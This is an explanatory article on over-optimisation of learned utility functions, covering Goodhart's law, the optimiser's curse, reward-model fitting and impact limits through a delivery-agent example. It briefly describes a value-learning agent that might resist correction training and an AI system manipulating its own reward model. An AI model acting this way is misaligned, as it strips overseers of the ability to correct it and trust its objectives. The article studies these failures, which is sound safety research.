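# Over-optimisation of learned utility functions, and limits on an agent's impact as a remedy

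## Learned utility functions and the objectives they stand for

A learned utility function scores outcomes or actions, and an AI system infers it from data such as people's choices, ratings or demonstrations. Designers use one when they cannot specify what they want in a form a machine can use. The system then acts on the inferred scores, which match the designers' wishes in some cases but not others. Over-optimisation means raising these scores past the point where the results the designers wanted start to get worse.

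Suppose a delivery company asks an AI agent to reduce late parcels, and the agent has five plans to choose from. Later sections also use this example. Each plan has a learned score *u*, which the agent inferred from people's judgements of ordinary plans. Each also has a true value *v* to the company and the city, but the agent cannot look this up. The impact *R* of a plan is a rough measure of how much it changes the world.

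| Plan | Learned score *u* | True value *v* | Impact *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Better routes | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C. Night shifts | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| D. Cancel every order likely to be late | 9 | −10 | 6 |
| E. Close the city's roads to other traffic | 10 | −60 | 9 |

The people who supplied the judgements saw only plans like A, B and C, and the learned score *u* ranks those three in the same order as *v*. But an agent that picks the plan with the highest *u* from all five closes the city's roads. Such a score could arise because the better ordinary plans have fewer late parcels, so a function that rewards little else fits the judgements well. That function would also reward cancelling orders and emptying the roads, since both reduce the number of late parcels.

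### Utility, proxies and optimisation pressure

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent is to prefer. It can express any preferences that are complete (of any two outcomes, one is better or they tie) and transitive (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z), as Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

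EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest probability-weighted total utility. If night shifts carried a one-in-four risk of a strike, and a strike scored −6, plan C would be worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6 = 3, and the agent would prefer better routes, which score 4. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out a fuller version, in which the utility function scores whole histories of actions and observations, and the agent looks ahead assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. The delivery table leaves out probabilities, histories and later steps, and gives each plan one certain outcome.

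The intended objective, *v* in the table, is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy, such as *u*, is any measure that a system optimises in its place. The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once it becomes a target.

The harm a faulty proxy does depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high scores. Searching more options before choosing the best, for example, increases the pressure. With the same scoring function throughout, an agent that only thinks of plans A to C chooses night shifts, which have a true value of 5. If it also thinks of D, the true value drops to −10, and with E it drops to −60.

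Designers can use *R* to restrain such an agent in two ways. An impact penalty subtracts an amount proportional to measured impact, so the agent maximises *u* − λ*R*, where λ is the number of points subtracted per unit of impact. With λ = 1 the five plans score 0, 3, 4, 3 and 1, and the agent picks night shifts. With λ = 0.5 they score 0, 3.5, 5, 6 and 5.5, and it cancels the orders. An impact limit is a fixed ceiling on *R*. A ceiling of 2 rules out D and E whatever their learned scores. If E's learned score were 20, a penalty with λ = 1 would reduce it to 11 and the agent would close the roads, but the ceiling would still rule that plan out. When Gabriel Murray proposed in 2017 that artificial agents should have the virtue of temperance, he called for limits on impact. Both methods need a usable formula for *R*, and finding one is a separate hard problem.

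### Why designers learn a utility function instead of writing one

Writing the objective by hand works for chess but quickly runs into trouble outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a formula over its sensor readings, and it is unclear what formula would capture a clean table. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without doing what people wanted. Taylor et al. (2016) likewise argue that naive attempts to formalise the goal of curing Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic" usually turn out, on inspection, to reward something unintended.

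*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the fullest statement of the difficulty. It examines Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build an agent that brings about as many recognised signs of happiness as it can. The agent would do best by mass-producing animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. The natural patch is to require that the emotions come from actual humans, but the agent could then score well by drugging people or, if drugs were banned, by directly manipulating the pleasure centres of their brains. Each patch rules out one method but leaves the agent maximising the number of recognised signs of happiness.

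Designers also cannot list in advance all the ways a system might meet its objective. Soares cites an evolutionary algorithm by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell that was meant to design an oscillating circuit. Nobody had thought of the circuit board as part of the search space, but the algorithm used the board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

No programmer can write out the rule for spotting a cat in a video, but a recogniser can be trained to do it. Perhaps a system could learn what to value in a similar way, instead of having its values coded directly. Armstrong (2015) writes in *Motivated Value Selection* that value learning attracts interest because coding values directly is very hard and mistakes may have serious consequences.

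*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gave an early formal account of learned utility functions. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner, an agent that maximises the reward signal it expects to receive, would often pursue goals that conflict with people's, because maximal reward is not a human goal. He instead defined a "value learner", an agent that starts without knowing its utility function and learns it, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function.

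*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a later adaptation of the idea, in which the agent holds a pool of candidate functions, with perhaps 3% confidence in one and 17% in another, and acts on their weighted average. This can help a good deal, but only if something close to the right function is in the pool and has enough weight. If the delivery agent gives 80% weight to *u* and 20% to *v*, road closure scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, cancellation 5.2 and night shifts 5.8, so the agent picks night shifts. With only 10% weight on *v*, however, it again picks cancellation, which scores 7.1 against 5.9 for night shifts.

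Petersen also raises the philosophical objection that a system can correct a value only against some further standard, and that standard looks like the real final value. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen, but only as a means to winning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer, which Petersen discusses, is that learning changes the agent's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. On that reading, a learned utility function is an estimate and can be wrong. The designers still have to write by hand the rule that turns observations into evidence.

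### Fitting a reward model to human choices

The most common rule of this kind today treats a person's choice between two options as evidence of which is better. The result is a reward model, a learned utility function that supplies the reward for training an agent. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments illustrate the steps.

Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They marked one clip as better, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The system stored each answer as a label that put all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each for a tie, and dropped pairs the contractor could not compare.

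A formula then has to connect labels to scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every item has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person choosing item *x* over item *y* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

When two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one option scores 2 points higher, the chance that it is preferred rises to 88%, and with a 4-point lead it rises to 98%. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game from a difference in points in much the same way. A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its length.

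Fitting the model means adjusting a neural network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label adds a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. For example, if the model gives one clip an 88% probability of being chosen and the rater chooses it, the loss is about 0.13. If the rater chooses the other clip, the loss is about 2.1, and the fitting procedure moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

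Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise predicted reward. Raters receive clips of the agent's new behaviour as it trains, so labelling, fitting and training happen at the same time. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to solve tasks including Atari games and simulated robot locomotion. Developers of language models use the same method, with pairs of written responses instead of clips, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

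The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. The zero for "do nothing" in the delivery table is therefore a convention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that for language models, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero level. This means that a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is not evidence that the first answer is better.

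### Where the errors come from

Some error comes from having too few labels. Suppose the raters in the delivery example choose by true value. Night shifts beat better routes by one point of *v*, so raters should choose night shifts about 73% of the time. In eight comparisons, night shifts will get exactly seven votes about a quarter of the time. The gap that best fits a seven-to-one vote is the natural logarithm of 7, just under 2 points, which is roughly the gap between *u* = 6 and *u* = 4 in the table. The learned utility function then ranks the two options correctly but makes the gap between them about twice as large as it should be.

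How many labels are enough depends on which pairs people compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) finds that two properties of the data determine the number needed: the margin, which is roughly how clear-cut the preference within a pair is, and the connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link the items to one another. The paper also proves that, if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, an ideal fit recovers the true choice probabilities. This guarantee covers only the pairs that occur in the data, so it does not apply to plan D, because nobody compared cancelling orders with anything.

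Raters also make mistakes, but random ones do little harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. The results still followed the trend predicted by the theory, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's hypothesis is that extra samples let the noise average out.

Mistakes that lean in one direction do not average out. A rater may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, and a model that fits such labels faithfully will reward confidence too. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines a less obvious case, in which raters have limited attention. He writes the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of choosing one option divided by the chance of choosing the other) as

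log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find after careful thought, β is the attention the rater gives the comparison, and η is a default bias, such as a preference for a familiar format. A near-even vote can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that takes effort to notice. The Bradley-Terry fit treats both cases as a small difference in value.

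Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. To illustrate Xing's pattern with invented numbers, suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, from best to worst, with 1,000 comparisons of each pair. X beats Y and Z by only 520 votes to 480 each, because its advantages are hard to spot. Y is visibly better than Z and wins by 620 to 380. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit orders items by total wins. X has 1,040 and Y has 1,100, so the reward model scores Y above X. Adding a million votes in the same proportions would reduce the statistical uncertainty but leave the order wrong.

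This is a theoretical result, and how often the problem arises in practice is less clear. Xing finds a cyclic pattern in human votes on pairs of language models from the website Chatbot Arena, and the pattern is larger than sampling noise would produce. No single score per model can represent it, which counts against the Bradley-Terry assumption. The pattern does not show that attention is the cause, since people's preferences might really be cyclic.

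The error that matters most for the delivery agent arises in situations unlike the training data. There, a reward model has to extrapolate from its labelled examples, and many different extrapolations fit the same labels. Soares retells an old parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, and the classifier had learned to distinguish them by brightness. It passed its tests because the test photographs came from the same two days. A value learner could fail in the same way. If its examples show happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, they all fit the concept "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness". A low-rated example of an animatronic doll proclaiming happiness would rule that concept out, but people would be unlikely to think of adding one.

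More labels would correct this if people knew which ones to collect. Soares adds that a capable agent might resist the correction. If the agent gives a high score to a world full of dolls and predicts that further training would lower that score, preventing the training may be the best action by its current scores.

### A wrong function and a poor pursuit of it

A bad outcome can result from poor planning even when the utility function is right. *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes the problem of defining the behaviour that people want from the problem of computing it, and the delivery agent could fail at either. If it has the true values *v* but a weak planner that misses the night-shift plan, it will choose better routes and lose one point, which a stronger planner would fix. If it has *u* and a planner that finds all five plans, it will close the roads. The fault in that case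 is in *u*, not the planning, and the stronger planner makes the outcome worse.

A better understanding of people does not automatically help the agent do what they want either. Soares compares this to contraception. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. A delivery agent could likewise predict quite accurately that the whole city would be furious about the road closure, but the prediction would not affect its choice unless it lowered *u*.

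## How maximisation seeks out errors in a utility function

An agent that always picks the plan with the highest learned score will act on overrated plans far more often than on underrated ones. Suppose the delivery agent is choosing between doing nothing, better routes, night shifts and a new plan, parcel lockers, which has a true value of 8 but a learned score of only 3. The agent picks night shifts, so the company gets 5 points of true value instead of 8. If the lockers were worth 3 but scored 8, the agent would pick them. The two errors are the same size, but they don't cancel out over many decisions, because a plan is more likely to top the list when its score is too high than when it is too low.

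The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this effect in systems that learn human values. *Goodhart's Curse* describes it as a cross between Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse, a result in decision analysis.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. For example, a bank's capital reserves are a fair guide to its stability until a regulator sets a target for them. Accountants then arrange the balance sheet to show the highest figure they legally can, and the figure becomes a worse guide. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in a 1997 article on audits of British universities: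 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording explains why the measure fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain that people now apply the law so widely that its meaning has become ambiguous. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

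**Regressional.** Selecting on a proxy selects for both the goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players, because ability also depends on other traits. More data help when the difference comes from having too few labels, as with the eight comparisons that exaggerated the gap between night shifts and better routes. They do not help when the proxy itself is inexact, just as measuring height more times would not show how well someone shoots.

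**Extremal.** Situations in which the proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two kinds. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the fitted relationship is too simple. Suppose the true value of *x* units of something is *x* − 0.01*x*², and people have only seen values of *x* up to 5. The second term subtracts at most 0.25 in that range, so "value equals *x*" fits well. But the true value is 0 at *x* = 100 and −200 at *x* = 200. In the second kind, a change in regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge's readings may match wind damage well in ordinary weather but be too low in winds above the gauge's design limit. More data from the extreme region cure both kinds, but more data from the ordinary region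 help very little.

In the **causal** variant, the person using the proxy intervenes in the world, and the intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' marks by changing them does not add to what the pupils have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version that affects language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Further observations would only confirm that length and quality go together. To expose the mistake, raters would have to compare plain answers with padded versions of the same answers. Even a full understanding does not always prevent this variant. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a builder with a correct model of the wind can still put up so many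 windmills that they slow the wind.

The **adversarial** variant needs a second agent with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, drivers paid a bonus for punctual deliveries could mark parcels as delivered before reaching the door. More data does not solve the problem, because the second agent responds to whatever measure is in use and can shape the new data too. When developers train an AI system on a reward model, the second agent could be the system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets this possibility aside, on the grounds that the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

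*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that the adversarial variant is too broad to be of much use. Both objections have some force. Goodhart was writing about relationships that collapse once they are used for control, whereas the shortfall of the tallest basketball players is there from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves allow that a hostile agent can work through any of the other three mechanisms, so "adversarial" describes who causes a failure more than how it happens. For a learned utility function, the most important distinction is between regressional and extremal failure, because the two differ so much in the damage they do.

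### How much error the best score contains

An option's score is *U* = *V* + ε, where *V* is its true value and ε is the error. If *V* and ε are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero, the regressional case has an exact formula for the average true value of options with a particular score *u*.

The trick is to look for a number *k* that makes *V* − *kU* uncorrelated with *U*. The covariance of *V* with *U* is just var(*V*), the variance of *V*, because the error is independent of *V*. The covariance of *kU* with *U* is *k* × (var(*V*) + var(ε)). Setting the two equal gives *k* = var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(ε)). Since *V* and *U* are jointly normal, "uncorrelated" also means "independent", so *V* − *kU* averages zero whatever the score turns out to be. Therefore

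E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(ε))

where E[*V* | *U* = *u*] stands for the average of *V* among options that score *u*. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, half of any score is error on average. If the errors have three times the standard deviation (a measure of spread), they have nine times the variance, and nine tenths of the score is error.

The next table applies this to an agent that picks the highest-scoring option from a given number of options. True values have a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

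| Options searched | Best score, error SD 1 | Its average true value | Best score, error SD 3 | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.18 | 1.22 |

With 1,000 options and an error standard deviation of 1, the agent expects about 4.6 and gets about 2.3. An agent with error-free scores would get about 3.2. With the larger errors, the agent expects just over 10 and gets about 1.

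The disappointment grows as the agent searches more options, but so does the true value of the option it picks. Even with the larger errors, an agent that searches 10,000 options does better on average than one that searches 10, and both do better than an agent that picks at random, which averages zero. A comment on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* makes the same point against people who treat the effect as a reason not to optimise: if some options are better than others, optimisers still tend to get better results than people who do not optimise, despite being disappointed. This depends on the shape of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that long-tailed errors can make optimisation harmful.

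### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimiser's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They describe an executive who pays for a study of several investments and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for that investment, the estimate for the investment she chooses will be too high on average.

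Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an executive who picks the option with the highest estimate is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Choosing differently would not improve the outcome, because the options are equally good.

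*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the general result in two steps. The disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. No option is worth more than the best one, so the disappointment is at least as large as the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's true value. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so that difference is at least as large as the best option's own estimate minus its true value. If the estimates are unbiased, this last quantity averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

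The curse weakens when the options differ more in value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, and their 2007 correction fixed an error in the original figures. With Δ = 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22). With Δ = 3, she picks the best option 98% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07. The curse also weakens when the estimates share their errors. If a consultant overrates every investment by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the choice is no worse.

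Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes how good options of this kind usually are. With normal distributions, this means multiplying each score by the *k* of the earlier formula. If all the scores are equally noisy, they shrink by the same factor and keep their ranking, so the agent makes the same choice as before but has an accurate idea of what it will get.

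Unequal noise in the estimates can lead to choosing a worse option. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. Each of the other nine holds 45 coins, but its label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest of the nine labels was 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

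In this example, more options make the outcome worse. One noisy box has a label above 50 about 26% of the time, but with nine noisy boxes, at least one label is above 50 about 94% of the time. Someone who trusts the labels would therefore average 48.7 coins when choosing between the exact box and one noisy box, but only 45.3 with nine noisy boxes. So the rise in true value in the earlier table also depends on the scores being about equally reliable. A person who knew how noisy each label was, and roughly how many coins such boxes hold, would discount the label of 60 and take the exact box.

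*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat ("just use Bayes"), while Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided". The two claims are about different losses. A Bayesian correction can remove the disappointment, but it cannot recover the information that the noise hides, so the best of 1,000 options still yields 2.3 rather than 3.2. Ben-Haim points out that the correction needs a prior and a description of the errors, and that in practice it is unclear where a decision-maker would get them. For a learned utility function, the designers would have to know how unreliable the scores are for plans that nobody has rated.

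### Why the delivery agent closes the roads

The learned score is within 1 point of the true value on the three plans the raters saw. But it is 19 points too high for cancelling orders and 70 points too high for closing the roads. The maximiser picks closing the roads, the plan with the largest error.

Correcting for noise would not have prevented this. Suppose the designers know the true values of the three ordinary plans and fit the best straight line through zero, which multiplies each learned score by about 0.88. The corrected scores are 5.3 for night shifts, 8.0 for cancelling orders and 8.8 for closing the roads. Closing the roads still scores highest, so the agent still chooses it, even though its true value is −60.

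None of the three ordinary plans closes the roads, so the raters' judgements of them give no information about how to score a closure. If a scoring function starts from *u* and subtracts *w* points from any plan that closes the roads, *w* = 0 and *w* = 70 fit those judgements equally well. This is the model insufficiency that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, since a function with the right value of *w* would have been accurate for both ordinary and extreme plans.

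If somebody asked a rater to compare closing the roads with doing nothing, the rater would almost certainly choose doing nothing. The reward model gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so that one label would add a very large loss, about 10, and the fitting procedure would sharply cut the score for closing the roads. But, as with Soares's animatronic doll, somebody has to think of asking for this comparison. Also, unless the model treated the two plans as similar, the label would not affect the score for cancelling orders, and the agent would cancel the orders next.

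The search also leads the agent towards plans of this kind. Night shifts have the highest score of any plan the raters saw, at 6, so any plan with a higher learned score is one that nobody rated. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation, which means estimating between known points, and extremal failure to extrapolation beyond them. It adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful. A weak planner that only considered ordinary plans would pass every test the company ran, and the results would give no warning about a stronger planner using the same scores.

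### Whether "proxy" is the right description

So far we have treated *v* as a fixed standard and *u* as an imperfect proxy for it. This is the usual view in machine learning. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues write in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that it is often appropriate to think of a reward function as a proxy for the true objective and not as its definition.

*Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in a series on the subject, disputes that there is a true objective to miss. It argues that humans are physical systems and do not have a fixed set of preferences inside them. Inferring a person's preferences requires choosing a model of that person and their surroundings, and different models give different answers. On this view, people can only compare one set of inferred values with another, and a theory that treats every departure from "true values" as an error makes value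 learning look hopeless from the outset.

The philosopher Sven Neth, by contrast, keeps the notion of a proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization* and asks when maximising one does harm. In his main model, several features of the world matter and the proxy covers only some of them. The learned score in the delivery example is a proxy of this kind, because it rewards punctuality and ignores traffic. Neth also mentions proxies that cover all the right features but weigh them wrongly, and proxies that measure something merely correlated with the goal.

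His simplest example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and the true value is their sum. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is worse than a starting world with 3 of each, which totals 6, but slightly better than one with 2 of each.

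Neth then asks how much has to be true about value for this sort of failure to occur, and his answer is surprisingly little. In the model, an agent that maximises a proxy eventually pushes every feature the proxy ignores down to its minimum. Neth proposes two conditions under which this is bad:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable worlds all keep at least one ignored feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. This condition only requires some fact about which worlds are best.
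- *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing. This condition requires an ordering of worlds from better to worse, but no exact numbers, and the ordering can leave some pairs unranked.

This answers a good part of the objection. Suppose one model of the city's residents is based on what they say and another on what they do. The first gives night shifts a value of 5 and road closure a value of −60, while the second gives them 3 and −20. Every number differs, but both models rank road closure below doing nothing, which is enough to call the agent's choice a failure. The objection is stronger where the models rank the plans differently. If one ranks night shifts above better routes and the other, because of the noise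 at night, ranks them below, there may be no fact about which plan a correct score would rank higher.

Neth doubts that decision theorists can avoid proxies by starting from preferences. An agent whose preferences obey axioms such as transitivity behaves as though it were maximising some utility function, and nobody has to write that function down. But he argues that the axioms don't restrict what the function rewards, so an agent could obey all of them and still kill everyone. Requiring the agent to learn people's preferences as well doesn't help much, in his view, because under suitable assumptions this is equivalent to learning their utility function.

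The notion of a proxy is harder to apply when the measure changes what people want, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. *Value capture* notes that this goes beyond optimising a proxy, because the people involved come to hold different values. If the delivery company's managers watched the count of late parcels for long enough, they might stop caring about anything else, and they would then regard cancelling every late order as a success. By their new values, *u* would contain no error on that plan. Neth agrees with Nguyen that something has gone wrong in such cases, and he attributes the harm to the loss of what people originally cared about. That explanation assumes that the original values are still the ones that count, which the managers would by then deny.

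## When the loss is disastrous and when it is slight

When the delivery agent closes the roads instead of adding night shifts, the company and the city lose 65 points of true value. When an executive trusts noisy estimates of equally good investments, she ends up disappointed but no worse off. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that the road closure is the typical case, so that maximising a slightly wrong utility function ends in disaster. The reasoning has four steps:

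1. People care about many things, and a learned utility function leaves some of them out.
2. Some of its errors are so large that very bad options outscore good ones.
3. Tests on ordinary data do not reveal those errors.
4. A capable agent finds one of the bad options and carries it out.

Researchers have proved mathematical results in support of each step, but the results depend on assumptions that may not hold for real systems.

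### Features that the function leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of features that people care about. True value rises with every feature, but each feature uses up a limited resource, so they cannot all be high at once. The designers give the agent a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the agent changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

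If the agent's optimisation of the proxy settles in a final state, every feature the proxy omits is provably at its minimum there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy covers. That would raise the proxy, so the optimisation would not have finished.

Over-optimising a proxy need not be disastrous. One example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each,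 a total of 16. As the system optimises the proxy, the total can rise to 20, when all four features are at 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 each and the other two are at zero, which gives a total of 14.1, only slightly worse than at the start.

The loss is much larger when a feature omitted from the proxy can fall further. In Neth's example of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, where 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20, an agent that maximises happiness alone ends with a total of 4.25 if beauty cannot go below 0. If beauty can fall to −10, the agent ends with happiness of 4.32 and beauty of −10, a total of −5.68. It gives up 10 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because the proxy ignores beauty. If beauty can fall to −100, the total is about −96.

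Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation is certain to push true value below any chosen level, whichever features the proxy covers. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, a feature the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each further gain in a feature adds less value and requires a larger sacrifice of other features. It fails if features trade one for one. If the limit in Neth's example were *x* + *y* ≤ 20, the agent could gain a unit of happiness for every unit of beauty it gave up, and the total could stay at 20 however far it went.

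A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading. The commenter reads the model as ruling out changes that help on every count, such as a more efficient design. The model does allow some changes that help on every count. In Neth's example, a world with 2 of each feature uses only 8 of the 20 units of resource, so the agent could raise both. But a maximiser keeps optimising after the spare resource is gone, when it can raise one feature only by lowering the other. The objection is therefore stronger for agents that stop before that point.

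The model also assumes that the agent can lower any feature without affecting the others, which seems a more serious weakness. If people cannot be happy in an ugly city, an agent that maximises happiness will look after beauty even though its objective doesn't mention it. In the delivery example, nothing similar protects other people's traffic, because the vans run faster on empty roads.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then change the agent so that it keeps every omitted feature at its starting level. Its proxy is the true value function with the omitted features fixed at those levels. The proxy therefore equals true value in every state the agent can reach, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Starting from 3 of each feature in Neth's example, the agent keeps beauty at 3 and raises happiness to 3.58. The total is 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

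This is a strong theoretical argument for limiting an agent's impact, but the designers have to correctly weigh the features they mention, and the agent has to keep unchanged many features that nobody has written down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

Another remedy is for a person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent might wreck a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain before the first check, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Replacement works better if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks. The person can then keep choosing a proxy that covers the features where a unit of resource currently adds the most value, so that true value rises at each step. If the agent also holds the omitted features constant,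 a suitable series of proxies leads to the best achievable world.

### Thin and heavy tails

With the normally distributed errors of the previous section, searching more options kept improving the result. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* considers other kinds of error. It treats a score as the sum of a true value *V* and an independent error *X*, and examines how the average *V* of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

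Whether the loss is disastrous or slight depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal distributions have thin tails. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Power laws have heavy tails. If the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*², then 64% of the values above 4 are also above 5.

Suppose an option's score of 6 is the sum of its value *V* and an error *X*. If *V* and *X* are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a split of 0 and 6. If instead the probability of each falls off as e^(−√|*x*|), a split of 0 and 6 is 2.8 times as likely as an even split. With tails this heavy, a very high score consists almost entirely of value or almost entirely of error, and if the errors have the heavier tail, it is nearly always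 error.

In the next table, true values again have a standard deviation of 1. The scores are exact except for one option in 1,000, where a fault adds a huge amount that varies widely between faulty options.

| Options searched | Chance that at least one is faulty | Average true value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

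An agent that searches 100 options does well, but one that searches 10,000 almost always picks a faulty option, so it does no better than an agent that picks at random.

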